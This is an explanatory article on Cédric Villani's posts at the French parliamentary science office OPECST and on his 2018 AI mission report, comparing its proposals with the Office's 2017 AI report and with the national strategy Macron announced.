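# Cédric Villani, OPECST and the French AI strategy of 2018

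## What is OPECST, and what posts did Villani hold there and in government?

The Office parlementaire d'évaluation des choix scientifiques et technologiques (OPECST) is a body of the French Parliament that studies science and technology for deputies and senators. Cédric Villani, a mathematician who entered the National Assembly in 2017, presided over it twice. From September 2017 to March 2018, while holding a leading post at OPECST, he also led a separate mission on artificial intelligence for the Prime Minister. President Emmanuel Macron based the national AI strategy of March 2018 on the mission's report.

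### The Office

The French Parliament has two chambers, the National Assembly and the Senate. Voters elect deputies to the Assembly directly, while an electorate made up mostly of local councillors chooses the senators. Half of the Senate is up for election every three years. The Office is one of the few permanent bodies that the two chambers share. It has eighteen deputies and eighteen senators, according to its leaflet, *Office parlementaire d'évaluation des choix scientifiques et technologiques* (2019).

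Parliament created OPECST by a law of 8 July 1983. Gérard Longuet, a senator who presided over the Office between Villani's two terms, explained why at a hearing in November 2019 (minutes in OPECST, *Compte rendu n° 58*, 2019). He said France had made some very large decisions, above all on nuclear electricity, with almost no debate in public or in Parliament, and that deputies and senators needed a shared set of facts before they could have that debate. The Office's legal task is therefore to inform Parliament about the consequences of scientific and technological choices. To do this, it gathers information, runs studies and makes evaluations, according to the law as quoted in Le Quotidien du Médecin's *L'OPECST, une interface entre le politique et le scientifique*.

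A study usually starts with a request from the governing board of one of the chambers or from a parliamentary committee. The Office then names rapporteurs from among its members, often a deputy and a senator together. For example, the deputy Claude de Ganay and the senator Dominique Gillot wrote its AI report of March 2017. The rapporteurs hold hearings alongside a steering committee of scientists, and the work takes from six months to more than a year. The Office also holds public hearings on matters in the news, and in early 2018 it began to discuss a new series of short notes.

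OPECST has no vote of its own and no power over ministers, though its members vote on bills as deputies and senators. Catherine Procaccia, a senator who had belonged to it since 2004, complained in July 2017 that the Office published well-regarded reports and then did not follow them up. She wanted members to table amendments so that the findings reached the law, according to OPECST's *Compte rendu n° 001* (2017). Villani met the same limit when he proposed, early on, adding a section on science and technology to the impact studies that the government must attach to its bills. More than two years later, at the OPECST hearing of November 2019, he admitted that it was still only a proposal.

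The Office is at Parliament's disposal and does not advise the government, as Longuet made explicit in 2019. He said France stood out among comparable countries because its executive had no formal scientific advice. There was a research council under the Prime Minister, but Villani remarked in OPECST's *Compte rendu n° 8* (2017) that he thought it had not met for two years.

Many members of the Office have no scientific training, so they rely on a scientific council of outside researchers. The council meets with them at least once a year to suggest subjects, and between meetings it helps them find experts. Villani sat on the council before he went into politics.

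### President, first vice-president, president again

Villani won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, in 2010, and directed the Institut Henri Poincaré, a mathematics institute in Paris. In June 2017 voters in Essonne, south of Paris, elected him to the National Assembly for Macron's new party, La République en marche. A month later he was president of OPECST.

The Office's bureau has eight members: a president, a first vice-president and six vice-presidents, three from each chamber. The 1983 law requires the president and first vice-president to come from different chambers. By custom, the presidency passes to the other chamber whenever the Senate renews part of its seats, normally every three years. The deputy Claude Birraux called this an established practice in OPECST's *Compte rendu n° 1* (2007). In OPECST's *Compte rendu n° 003* (2017), Bruno Sido, a senator who had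 been both president and first vice-president, pointed out that the tradition was unwritten. He still thought it a good one, and compared it to the Jesuits, among whom one goes up and then comes down again.

This is why Villani's first presidency was short. The Office has to choose a new bureau after an election to either chamber, and in 2017 there were two, for the Assembly in June and for half of the Senate in September. On 13 July 2017 the members elected Villani president unopposed, by acclamation. Before the vote, the oldest member, Christian Namy, who was chairing the meeting, reminded them that the new president would have to step down after the Senate elections. Sido became first vice-president.

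Villani was therefore president of the Office when his government mission began on 8 September. On 27 September, he told the scientific council that he and Sido would soon exchange titles. However, custom determines only which chamber holds the presidency, not who fills it, and on 9 November 2017 the post went to another senator, Longuet, a former defence minister from the conservative group Les Républicains, who stood unopposed. Villani then stood for first vice-president, also unopposed, according to the minutes in OPECST's *Compte rendu n° 004* (2017). He seems to have taken the change with good humour. Longuet thanked him for his elegance, and two years later Villani told a hearing that Longuet had snatched the post from him.

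He remained first vice-president for almost three years. After the next Senate elections the presidency returned to the Assembly, and on 22 October 2020 the members chose Villani as president by acclamation, with Longuet as first vice-president (minutes in OPECST's *Compte rendu n° 81*, 2020). By then he no longer belonged to Macron's majority and sat with no group, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Cédric Villani est élu président de l'Office parlementaire d'évaluation des choix scientifiques*.

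Press accounts tend to be unclear about this sequence. Agra's *Cédric Villani reconduit à la tête de l'OPECST* dated the vote 23 October 2020, a day after it took place, and presented it as a renewal, as if he had been president throughout. Le Quotidien du Médecin likewise described him as president since the start of the legislature, which leaves out the three years when Longuet held the post. The difference matters because Villani was first vice-president, no longer president, when he submitted his AI report and when the government began to carry out its strategy.

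Villani's second presidency ended when he lost his seat in the Assembly elections of June 2022. On 19 July the Office elected another deputy, Pierre Henriet, to replace him. Longuet, who chaired that meeting as the oldest member, said he was sorry to see Villani go, according to the minutes (OPECST, 2022).

### The mission for the Prime Minister

At his first meeting as president, in July 2017, Villani told his colleagues that the Office should be ready to respond if the government put a question to it, which he said governments had rarely done. Eight weeks later, Prime Minister Édouard Philippe put a question about AI to Villani rather than to the Office.

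Under a rule dating from 1958, a member of Parliament cannot normally also hold an unelected public post. The exception is the temporary mission, which article LO 144 of the electoral code allows a deputy to carry out for the government for up to six months while keeping the seat. According to a written government answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the government first issues a decree that cites the article, then a letter of mission that defines the subject. The decree can be as short as one sentence, as in the Journal officiel de la République française's *Décret du 4 décembre 2024 chargeant une députée d'une mission temporaire* (2024), in which Prime Minister Michel Barnier gave the deputy Véronique Louwagie a mission on simplifying administration to save money.

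If the government extends a mission past six months, the deputy's substitute automatically takes over the seat. Some senators considered this open to abuse, and the Sénat's *Proposition de loi organique relative au cumul d'une mission temporaire* aimed to stop it. Others wanted to abolish the missions. Portelli (2016), reporting to the Senate's law committee, examined a bill by Jacques Mézard and several colleagues to do this.

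The argument resumed just before Villani's appointment. In July 2017 a bill on the regulation of public life contained an article to abolish temporary missions, but deputies voted to remove that article. Warsmann, Zumkeller and colleagues (2017), in *Amendement n° 166*, defended the missions as a way to involve deputies and senators early in questions that may later become bills. The deputy Diard, in *Amendement n° 219*, proposed the same deletion and traced the safeguards in article LO 144, the six-month limit and the ban on payment, to the separation of powers. So Philippe was using an ordinary instrument, though many parliamentarians disliked it.

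Villani, Schoenauer and colleagues date the mission from 8 September 2017 to 8 March 2018 in their report, *Donner un sens à l'intelligence artificielle* (2018). That is the full six months, and any extension would have cost Villani his seat. They call it a "mission parlementaire", which is a little misleading because Parliament had not asked for the mission, although a parliamentarian led it. In his foreword, Villani describes the report as written to advise the government.

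Villani summarised Philippe's letter for the Office on 7 December 2017. It asked him to propose an AI strategy for the coming years, covering economic policy, administration, law, culture and education. The first aim was to make France and Europe as competitive as possible in AI by building on their strengths and repairing their weaknesses. The second was to ensure that the whole of society benefited and that AI served just and fair ends instead of deepening inequality, which Villani regarded as the classic risk of any great wave of innovation.

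He was not an AI specialist. He told the same OPECST meeting that about ten years earlier he had advised a close collaborator to think hard before moving into AI, because not much was happening in the field and it perhaps had no great future. He was later surprised to find recent AI papers citing his books on optimal transport, the mathematics of finding the most efficient way to move a quantity from one distribution to another.

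For expertise he had a team, and its members came from the state's research and digital bodies:

| Member | Employer and post |
|---|---|
| Marc Schoenauer | Inria, the national research institute for computing: research director |
| Yann Bonnet | Conseil national du numérique, an advisory council on digital policy: secretary general |
| Charly Berthet | Conseil national du numérique: head of legal and institutional affairs |
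| Anne-Charlotte Cornut | Conseil national du numérique: rapporteur |
| François Levin | Conseil national du numérique: head of economic and social affairs |
| Bertrand Rondepierre | Direction générale de l'armement, the defence procurement agency: armaments engineer |

Four of the mission's six core staff worked for the same council. None of the six came from the Office's secretariat, whose staff belong to the administrations of the two chambers. Ten more people gave support. In the foreword, Villani counts seven full-time team members, one more than are listed. Ministers were involved from the start as well as at the end. Villani thanked Mounir Mahjoubi, the junior minister for digital affairs, for his full support in setting the mission's initial directions.

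By early December, about halfway through the mission, some 600 people had been in touch with the team, and it had heard around 250 of them, mostly at round tables. It had also just opened an online platform for public contributions. The team travelled to Palo Alto, Beijing, London and Tel Aviv, among other places.

Villani remained active in the Office during the AI mission. OPECST's *Compte rendu n° 10* (2018) lists a presentation scheduled for 8 February 2018, a month before the mission ended, in which he and Longuet would give the Office's conclusions on the algorithm that allocated university places. In December, he reported on the mission to the Office as its first vice-president. Longuet introduced the AI work that day as a government commission and welcomed Villani as the link between it and the Office's own work for Parliament.

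| Dates | Villani's role | Who appointed him | Who received the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 July to 9 November 2017 | President of the Office | Members of the Office | Parliament |
| 8 September 2017 to 8 March 2018 | Head of the government's AI mission | Prime Minister Édouard Philippe | The government |
| 9 November 2017 to 22 October 2020 | First vice-president of the Office | Members of the Office | Parliament |
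| 22 October 2020 to June 2022 | President of the Office | Members of the Office | Parliament |

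## What did OPECST's work give to the government mission?

Villani's mission drew openly on the study of AI that OPECST had finished in March 2017, six months before the mission began. It is less clear whether the mission also drew on the hearing OPECST held that November on the algorithms that public bodies use.

### The report of March 2017

The Senate's economic affairs committee asked for the study on 29 February 2016, about two weeks before AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, completed its win over the Go champion Lee Sedol. The Office had already looked at robots and the law, digital health and big data in farming, but never at AI as a whole. In May it gave the job to Claude de Ganay and Dominique Gillot. Neither was a scientist, and Gillot later described the pair as curious parliamentarians.

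De Ganay and Gillot (2017) write in *Pour une intelligence artificielle maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée* that they had a little over six months to investigate, and they call their work exploratory for that reason. The Office first needed a feasibility study, which was not ready until late June, and parliamentary work stopped at the end of February 2017 because of the elections. They interviewed specialists in France and travelled to Switzerland, Britain, Belgium and the United States, where they visited Google, Facebook and Apple as well as universities. On 19 January 2017 they held a day of public hearings at the Senate. About 97,000 people watched live on Facebook, which the rapporteurs reported as a record for the chamber. The Office adopted the report on 14 March.

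The rapporteurs also had to narrow the subject. They kept research, ethics, law and education, and put economics and industry second because these were further from the Office's speciality. They left out medicine because it deserved its own report, and defence because it was largely a matter for international regulation and the armed forces were unlikely to tell them much.

Ethics became the report's unifying theme, and much of its purpose was to reassure people. De Ganay and Gillot wrote that no serious argument supported the open letter of January 2015 on the dangers of AI. They called the idea of an imminent superintelligence a fantasy and the long-term threat uncertain. This seems a little dismissive, given that they had met Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known academics to take the danger seriously. But they cited a lecture by Yann LeCun, Facebook's head of AI research,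 on how to align the values of future machines with human morals, and agreed that the question was already worth asking.

The proposal on safe and transparent algorithms has the most technical detail of the rapporteurs' fifteen. It includes emergency stops, logs that let investigators trace a faulty decision, and a charter under which people would always know whether they were dealing with a machine. The rapporteurs admitted that all this might not be feasible. They did not cost their programme themselves, but passed on an estimate from Bertrand Braunschweig, the director of Inria's Saclay centre, of €100 million a year for ten years in public and private money combined.

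Meanwhile, the government launched France IA in January 2017, an initiative begun by Axelle Lemaire, the junior minister for digital affairs, and followed it with a national plan in March. De Ganay and Gillot welcomed France IA as an important step in organising French researchers and wanted the next government to continue the plan. But they complained that the plan had come too late to fit into the existing national research strategies. They had also heard that it might steer state investment towards separate subfields, such as computer vision or robotics, when they wanted large projects that cut across subfields.

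### The meeting of 7 December 2017

Halfway through the mission, Villani presented it to the Office and credited both reports. He said France IA marked the moment when French politicians woke up to AI, later than in some countries but earlier than in many in Europe. He added that it mapped the field very well despite being written in a hurry, and that the Office's report had been very useful in setting the mission's direction. According to the OPECST minutes, Gillot, who had since left the Senate, had already sat in on one of the mission's hearings, and the team was going to interview her formally to check its results against hers.

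He then said that the mission would update the diagnosis, go further into questions that de Ganay and Gillot had already identified, and above all propose actions. He thought the main problem was how to get from the present situation to the one France wanted. He gave China as an example of how quickly the diagnosis had aged. In March the rapporteurs had written of potential Chinese giants, and by December these companies had become giants. Gillot replied that the rapporteurs had seen the Chinese companies growing fast and had only wondered when they would become dominant.

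By then the mission had also run workshops for deputies and senators, so that they would know the subject before any legislation reached them. Villani set out six lines of work:

- industrial policy, starting with health, transport, defence and the environment
- data
- jobs and training
- ecology
- ethics, trust and responsibility
- research

In a few places Villani tied the mission's thinking directly to the earlier report. He presented the work on modernising industry as a continuation of it. He defended the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation, but argued against making European data rules any heavier, and noted that de Ganay and Gillot had already given the same advice. He also referred back to their report when discussing an ethics body.

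Gillot approved of the whole approach and was touched that the mission saw itself as continuing her work. She now chaired the national advisory council on disability, and her one request was that disabled people have a visible place in the strategy, partly because tools designed for the most demanding users often end up helping everyone. Villani agreed and gave the television remote control as an example, but his mission's report has no separate heading for disability. Longuet had spoken before the presentation, mainly about the Office's duty to inform the rest of Parliament, and had to hand the chair to Sido before the discussion.

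The outside experts were also friendly, but they challenged particular points. Villani had reported that Europe was tens of billions of euros behind North America in infrastructure investment. Gérard Roucairol, honorary president of the Académie des technologies, answered that Europe, and France in particular, had caught up in large computers, and that AI needed specialised processors inside machines the French already knew how to build. He also warned against treating AI as a substitute for existing knowledge. For example, an AI system that monitors an electrical network will not necessarily learn the laws of circuits by itself, so engineers have to build them in. Villani said he agreed on every point.

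The philosopher Jean-Michel Besnier was more worried about the word "intelligence". He had long taught that being intelligent meant resisting automatic behaviour, and now AI had tied the word to algorithms. He wanted scientists to work with artists on how the public imagines the technology. The 2018 report contains several science-fiction stories, though nothing shows that Besnier's remark prompted them.

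Max Dauchet, who chaired CERNA, a commission on the ethics of digital research, objected to the scope, saying that the ethical questions were sharper in AI but arose with digital technology in general. His objection is relevant to what happened to the ethics body.

### How much carried over

The two reports overlap a good deal:

| Proposal in the 2017 report | Nearest recommendation in the 2018 report | Match |
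|---|---|---|
| 1. No heavy legal constraints on research; European or international rules | Temporary relief from some rules for experiments, but new collective rights over data | Partial |
| 2. Safe, transparent and fair algorithms; a charter | Expert audits and research on explainability | Same aim, different means |
| 3. Ethics courses in specialised degrees | Ethics throughout the training of engineers and computer scientists | Close |
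| 4. A national ethics institute | A national ethics committee | Close |
| 5. Ambitious retraining for workers | Trials of new ways to fund vocational training | Same aim, different means |
| 6. A stronger place for basic and public research | Double the starting pay of public researchers | Same aim, different means |
| 7. European industrial champions and support for start-ups | Data sharing, quality labels and public purchasing | Weak |
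| 8. Research money for socially useful work | Four priority sectors chosen partly for the public interest | Partial |
| 9. One to three centres of excellence | A network of interdisciplinary institutes, the 3IA | Close |
| 10. Prize competitions and large labelled datasets | Innovation competitions and shared data platforms | Close |
| 11. More women and minorities in AI research | A target of 40% women among students of digital subjects | Partial |
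| 12. Computing, including AI, in schools | Stronger teaching of mathematics and computing | Close |
| 13–15. Public campaigns, a trade fair, less alarmist images of AI | Public debate led by the ethics committee | Partial |

The agreement shown in this table is, on its own, weak evidence that the mission took ideas from the Office. In the foreword to the 2018 report, Villani names the Office's report as one of several excellent sources. The others include France IA and work on the ethics of algorithms by the CNIL, the French data protection authority. He does not say there what the mission took from each.

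Some of the matches also have another likely origin. Villani was leading a second mission in the same months, on mathematics teaching, with the schools inspector Charles Torossian, so he had little need of the Office's advice that French schools should teach more mathematics and computing. He told the Office that the hardest finding of his hearings was that scientists left for Facebook and Google because they had more freedom there, down to buying small equipment with a company card. Gillot had separately reached the same conclusion after seeing that employees in California could take replacement equipment from open cupboards, with only random checks.

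Some parts of the 2018 report could hardly have come from the Office. De Ganay and Gillot had deliberately left aside health and defence, two of the report's four priority sectors. None of their fifteen proposals dealt with AI's energy consumption, which has a chapter in the 2018 report. The two texts also differ on industry. De Ganay and Gillot wanted European champions modelled on Airbus, while Villani and colleagues doubted that Europe needed its own Google and put more weight on access to data.

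Villani had promised in December to move from questions to actions, and the treatment of opaque algorithms is a good example of what the mission added. De Ganay and Gillot explained that nobody had a satisfactory theory of why deep learning works so well, and they asked for more research. They did not think public authorities should choose between technologies, but they wanted transparent methods to have priority where these performed equally well. Villani and colleagues accepted the diagnosis but pointed out that transparent methods generally performed worse. So they proposed a body of sworn experts who could test a system from outside. To check a recruitment site for sex discrimination, for instance, the experts would submit large numbers of invented CVs from men and women with the same careers and compare the interviews and salaries offered. The company might have to open a special interface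 for the test, and the experts would need to check that they were testing the version in use.

### The ethics body

The ethics body is the clearest case of influence, because Villani himself linked it to the Office's work. The idea began outside the Office. SYMOP, a trade association for makers of production machinery, had proposed a national ethics committee for robotics, and Dauchet and the computer scientist Laurence Devillers had suggested one for AI when they spoke to the rapporteurs.

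De Ganay and Gillot proposed a national institute for the ethics of AI and robotics. It would lead public debate, study unwanted effects and make proposals to the authorities. They also wanted it to coordinate research on explaining what algorithms do, because they thought Inria should not be doing this alone. AI researchers, social scientists and associations would take part, and private companies could pay some of the cost.

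The subject came up in December 2017 when Michel Amiel, a senator and doctor, asked whether the coming revision of the bioethics laws would cover AI. Villani said it would, then set out three options for a permanent body. The first was to extend the remit of the CCNE, France's national ethics committee for the life sciences and health. The second was to use the CNIL or the Conseil national du numérique. Most of his core staff came from the Conseil, but he thought both bodies would have conflicts of interest on some subjects. The third was a new independent body, perhaps sharing a few members with the CCNE. Villani was undecided but leaned towards this option, and he pointed out that de Ganay and Gillot had favoured it too. A separate body would show that the subject mattered, and it could deal with economic and environmental questions far from bioethics.

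The 2018 report followed that preference. Villani and colleagues proposed a national consultative ethics committee for digital technologies and AI, separate from the CCNE but modelled on it. The President, ministers, the presidents of the two chambers and public institutions could ask for an opinion, and the committee could also take up subjects on its own initiative. Citizens might also be able to refer questions to it and sit as members. As in the December proposal, the two committees would share members, and they could give joint opinions on subjects such as health data.

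The Office's idea reached the final report in a different form. The 2017 institute would have coordinated research and taken company money, whereas the 2018 committee was mainly meant to advise and organise debate, and its members were to be independent of private interests. The scope had also widened from AI and robotics to digital technologies in general. Dauchet had argued for this in December, and his intervention may have helped, although he had other ways to reach the mission.

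In 2019 a pilot committee for digital ethics began work within the CCNE. This was closer to the first option on Villani's list than to the one he preferred, and it was not yet the separate institution that both reports had recommended.

### The hearing on university admissions

The Office's other contribution may have been its round table of 16 November 2017 on public algorithms. One of the cases discussed was APB (Admission Post-Bac), the national system that matched school leavers with places in higher education. Some of the experts came back on 7 December, when the discussion returned to APB.

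Dauchet recalled that some scientists had wanted candidates to express their wishes differently so that the system could use the best matching algorithm known. He applauded the algorithm as a scientist, but asked whether this meant shaping people to suit the software, even in a case this simple. Villani answered that APB had historically used the Gale–Shapley algorithm, an American method that pairs two groups according to their ranked preferences, and that its inventors had started from the needs of university admissions. He agreed that the algorithm should fit the people, within limits. For example, the Office would have to rule out the perfect method if it took a year to put into practice.

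Villani drew mainly political lessons from the hearing. He thought the people in charge of APB had managed it very badly, whatever the choice of algorithm, and had said so in an article two days earlier. In his view, politicians had to know exactly who decided what and could not blame the algorithm for the result. He read France's 1978 data protection law in the same way, as requiring that a human being be able to answer for and explain any decision an official makes using an algorithm. He had also talked at length with the ministry team building Parcoursup, the system that replaced APB, and thought the team understood the problem.

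Villani and colleagues made the same argument in the ethics chapter of the 2018 report, writing that it must be possible to hold a human being responsible at every point of the reasoning and citing the same law. They had time to use the hearing, since the Office's conclusions were due before the mission ended. But their examples in that passage come from policing and the courts, chiefly an American program that scored defendants' risk of reoffending and was harsher on black people than on white people. They do not mention APB there, and Villani does not include the hearing among the sources he thanks in the foreword. The hearing may have strengthened a conviction he already held, but the principle was forty years old and the mission could easily have reached it without the Office.

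## What did the 2018 report propose, and what did the government take up?

Villani's team published its report on 28 March 2018, and Macron presented his strategy the next day at the Collège de France in Paris. *Un bref aperçu du rapport Villani 2018* (Besse, Garivier and colleagues, 2018) gives both dates. On 5 April, Villani told a joint meeting of OPECST and the Assembly's economic affairs committee that he had planned a four-month mission but extended it to six because the subject was complex. He said the extra time let his team work fairly closely with the government before the announcement (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 14*, 2018). The team and the government may therefore have agreed in advance on the points that the report and the strategy share.

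### Direction, meaning and explanation

Villani chose the title *Donner un sens à l'intelligence artificielle* because "donner un sens" can mean to set a direction, to give a meaning or to explain. He wanted public policy to set a direction for AI, a field that had grown up largely outside it. In their introduction, Villani and his colleagues grouped industrial policy, research and ecology under direction, and the effects of AI on work, inequality and discrimination under meaning. Explanation covered informing the public and research into why AI systems produce the results they do.

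Data came first because the AI of the time learned from large collections of examples, and a few very large companies held most of them. Villani told the April meeting about a medical study in which the results depended much more on the quality of the database than on the choice of algorithm. He thought the competition for data and the competition for researchers were the most urgent, which is also why public research ranked so high.

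Villani and colleagues argued for sovereignty because they expected the countries that led in AI to capture much of the value of the industries it transformed, and to control the systems. They said France and Europe were in some ways already becoming "digital colonies", a phrase from a 2013 Senate report. One of their examples was the French domestic intelligence service's use of software from the American company Palantir. They did not think the market would correct this by itself, so they wanted the state to act, together with the rest of Europe because France was too small a market.

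During the April meeting, a member of the public raised online the tension between sharing data and protecting it. Villani answered that protection had to come first because people who did not trust the system would stop sharing. He compared the GDPR, which was to take effect the following month, to a safety net that allows acrobatics.

### The six parts

The first part, on the economy and data, is the longest. Villani and colleagues wanted companies to pool data, with the state as a trusted intermediary, and thought the state could in some cases force private companies to open data of general interest. To avoid spreading money thinly, they chose four priority sectors that mattered to the public and needed a push from the state: health, transport, the environment, and defence and security. Each would have a platform offering data, software and computing power to researchers, companies and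 public bodies, with different levels of access. Companies could also test products in "sandboxes", where the authorities would temporarily relax some rules and help companies comply with the others. To bring AI into the state's own work, the team proposed a coordinator across ministries, supported by about thirty specialists, and a reform of public purchasing, which was worth nearly €70 billion a year.

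Five annexes cover education, health, agriculture, transport, and defence and security. These differ from the priority sectors, which include the environment but not education or agriculture.

The main proposal for research was the network of 3IA institutes. Villani spoke of four to six, which would often bring together existing teams. His team described them as free zones for AI, where researchers would have far less paperwork and receive substantial salary supplements. Companies could train their engineers there and start joint projects under ready-made contracts. The team also wanted a supercomputer designed for AI and a package giving access to a private cloud service. They admitted that public laboratories could never match the pay at Google or Facebook, but thought the gap had grown large enough to discourage even graduates committed to public research, so they called doubling starting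 salaries a minimum.

Villani called the third part, on work, the vaguest, because economists started from different assumptions and reached different conclusions. In response, the team proposed a permanent public laboratory to try to anticipate changes in jobs and test ways of helping the workers most at risk. Existing training schemes left much of the initiative to workers, and some people are much better placed than others to plan a change of career.

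The team also saw a problem with how France paid for training. *Le rapport Villani en 10 pages* (2018), a summary published by the regional state office DREETS Centre-Val de Loire, explains it most clearly. Companies contribute according to their payroll, so a firm that writes software for self-driving cars may employ few people and take much of the value in the transport business, yet pay almost nothing towards retraining the drivers. The team proposed negotiations across a whole chain of companies, perhaps with trials organised by the International Labour Organization. This is one of the more original ideas in the report, though it would be very hard to carry out.

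In the fourth part, on ecology, Villani and his team warned that by 2040 the world's need for data storage might exceed the available production of silicon. They proposed a platform to measure the environmental impact of digital products, with a simple tool that would let anyone compare them. They also wanted the state to release its data on weather, energy, farming and biodiversity by 2019, and supported neuromorphic chips, which are inspired by the brain and may use much less energy.

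The audits by sworn experts are in the fifth part, on ethics. Villani and colleagues also proposed there to make a discrimination impact study part of designing a system and to make group lawsuits over data more effective. They discussed predictive policing and autonomous weapons as well. Villani told the April meeting that everyone agreed on banning killer robots but nobody knew how to define them precisely, which would make such a law difficult to write.

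The last part, on inclusion, sets a target of 40% women among students of digital subjects. The deputy Marie-Noëlle Battistel noted that the deadline was only two years away and asked how the government could reach the target. Villani admitted that it was ambitious but said that without a target the effort would fade. He put most faith in mentoring and personal persuasion, because changing a culture takes much longer. He said that in mathematics, his own subject, the share of women entering the École normale supérieure, an elite college, was no higher than twenty-five years earlier and probably lower. He also argued that teams without diversity tend to build biased databases, which make systems work less well.

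None of these proposals came with a cost estimate. Battistel asked about this too, and Villani said that the team had made many calculations but had deliberately left the figures out. The policy covered research, industry, training, transport and defence, whose budgets differ enormously in size, and he thought a single total would have combined amounts that were not comparable. Some measures were also more urgent than others, and the spending could be spread over time. This is a fair argument against a single total, but a weaker one against separate estimates for each measure. Without those, members of Parliament could not easily tell which proposals were cheap and which the government might drop because of their cost.

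### What Macron announced

*Stratégie nationale de recherche en IA* (November 2018), a press kit from the Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur et de la Recherche, gives the fullest official account of the speech. Two news summaries, Digital Watch's *French president launches national AI strategy* and PSA BDP's *Macron eyes AI at European level* (2018), add details on experiments and private data. The table compares these accounts with the report.

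| Proposal in the report | What the government announced | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Open public data and shared platforms | Both, plus a "health data hub" | Adopted |
| Power to open some private data | A European debate on access to large private databases | Deferred |
| Temporary relief from rules for experiments | Rules that allow experiments, and tests of autonomous vehicles | Adopted |
| Four to six 3IA institutes | Institutes in four or five places, coordinated by Inria | Adopted |
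| Double the starting pay of public researchers | Individual chairs to attract leading researchers | Reduced |
| Easier movement between public research and industry | Researchers may spend 50% of their time on a private project, up from 20% | Adopted |
| Three times as many people trained in AI | Twice as many students | Reduced |
| A public laboratory on work | Discussions with the labour minister | Deferred |
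| A platform to measure environmental impact | No equivalent listed | Left out |
| Audits of algorithms by sworn experts | A general aim of transparent and fair algorithms | Reduced |
| A national ethics committee | An international expert body; the form of the national one undecided | Deferred |
| 40% women in digital courses | No target listed | Left out |

The ministry presented its list as examples, so Macron did not necessarily reject the ideas it left out. Still, it is fairly clear that the government took up most of the research programme and the less coercive measures on data. It was much more cautious about private companies' data and public-sector pay, and it gave little attention to the proposals on work, ecology and women, which had helped make the report more than an industrial plan.

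In one respect, Macron was more ambitious than Villani's team, which had concentrated on a national ethics committee. He wanted a worldwide group of AI experts, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, to inform public debate.

The report gave no budget figure, but the government committed €1.5 billion of public money over the five-year presidential term. Campus France's *Discours d'Emmanuel Macron sur l'intelligence artificielle au sommet AI For Humanity* (2018) lists a further €500 million in private funding. Villani told the April meeting that the government had roughly doubled the planned annual spending, because the earlier France IA report had envisaged the same €1.5 billion over about ten years. He added that the sum covered research, defence and some industrial development, and that money for training might come later.

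Bertrand Pailhès, the national coordinator of the strategy, gave OPECST a breakdown for 2018 to 2022 in September 2019, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de M. Bertrand Pailhès, coordonnateur national de la stratégie d'intelligence artificielle* (2019):

| Area | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
| Research | €700 million |
| Defence | €400 million |
| Economy, including large innovation challenges | €290 million |
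| Public services, including health | The rest, at first about 10% of the total |

These figures are rounded and do not add up exactly. The €400 million for defence is separate from the "nearly €400 million" in the ministry's press kit, which was for calls for projects and innovation challenges. More than a quarter of the money for the strategy, which the government had named "AI for Humanity", went to defence.

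Pailhès described the €1.5 billion as additional to what France already spent on AI research. He compared it with a press estimate that the Chinese government was investing $13.5 billion over three years. The French sum was substantial for a European state, but far too small to compete with China on spending alone.

### Objections and replies

The first reactions from industry were warm. Syntec Numérique, the trade body for digital companies, welcomed the plan the day after the speech in a press release, *Annonces du Président de la République sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2018), because spreading AI through the whole economy had been one of its main demands. Olivier Ezratty, who writes about technology on his blog Opinions Libres, expected this. In *Ce que révèle le Rapport Villani*, he complained that every French digital plan pleases the people whose subject it promotes and then fails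 to make France a world leader.

At the time of the launch, DeepMind, Fujitsu and Samsung announced that they would open or expand research in France, and IBM promised to do more there. Villani told the April meeting that his fellow researchers were afraid these companies would absorb France's scientists. A member of the public asked online whether seeking French leadership contradicted helping American and Asian giants to settle in the country.

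Villani saw no contradiction. He said that if nobody wanted to invest in France, the country would no longer count, and that a protectionist policy would throw away the momentum. He thought the right response was to improve French research with more money and less administration. Ezratty wrote of letting wolves into the sheepfold and expected salaries to rise at the expense of local employers, but he thought the laboratories could attract capital and help start-ups, as he believed they had in Israel.

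Villani's answer is reasonable, but it depends on public research becoming attractive enough to compete. The report mainly proposed higher pay, which Opinions Libres reported had already met resistance because the government did not want to discuss public salaries in general. The government therefore welcomed the laboratories at once but adopted only part of the protection Villani thought researchers needed.

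In April, Battistel raised the second objection, that the report neglected software and industry. Villani replied that researchers around the world shared their algorithms, so the fiercest competition was over data and the ability to run experiments. On industry, he said that AI depended on the strength of the sector using it. In robotics, for example, he said most robots still followed programmed behaviour and did not learn, so Europe would have to build on its existing manufacturers. He favoured an alliance between France, Germany and Italy.

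This would not have satisfied Ezratty, who doubted that data was so decisive. He pointed out that the more open a dataset is, the less advantage it gives any one company. He counted 135 proposals in the report, of which 113 concerned the use of AI or its market in France, and found almost nothing on how a French start-up could sell to the United States or Asia. He was also annoyed that a section on AI components led to a supercomputer for researchers, which would probably run on American chips, and that the transport chapter did not mention Valeo, a large French car parts supplier.

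He is a little harsh on components, since the ecology part does support new kinds of chips. But the point about foreign markets is strong, and Villani's answer about data does not resolve it. A shared platform for French health records could improve French hospitals without producing a company known abroad.

Ezratty blamed the mission's method of hearing people in groups of five to twenty for about two hours, with five to ten minutes for each person to speak and discuss. He thought this encouraged everyone to defend their own interests, and that researchers did best because there were researchers on the team. He offered no proof, but his explanation fits the parts of the report that the government adopted most readily.

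Others objected that the report left out culture. *Une intelligence (artificielle) sans imagination*, an essay on the website of the artist Grégory Chatonsky, turns the report's title against Villani by asking what can give AI a meaning if culture cannot. It notes that Villani's team recognised how far science fiction had shaped AI but drew no practical conclusion from this. The essay also complains more broadly that the team treated companies as reliable partners and ignored the conflicts of interest between them and everyone else.

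Villani and colleagues explained in their introduction that AI affected every sector, including sport and culture, and that a report covering them all would have been indigestible. That is a good reason for not giving culture an annex, but it does not really explain why a report with well over a hundred proposals and several science-fiction stories has no section on arts policy.

### The danger of autonomous AI

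When Villani presented the ethics part to the April meeting, he said that "for now and for a long time" the danger was not AI becoming autonomous or the singularity, by which he meant the idea that machines will one day improve beyond human control. He said that he, his whole team and every expert in Europe working on the subject were convinced of this, and he named Yann LeCun among the world's leading experts who agreed.

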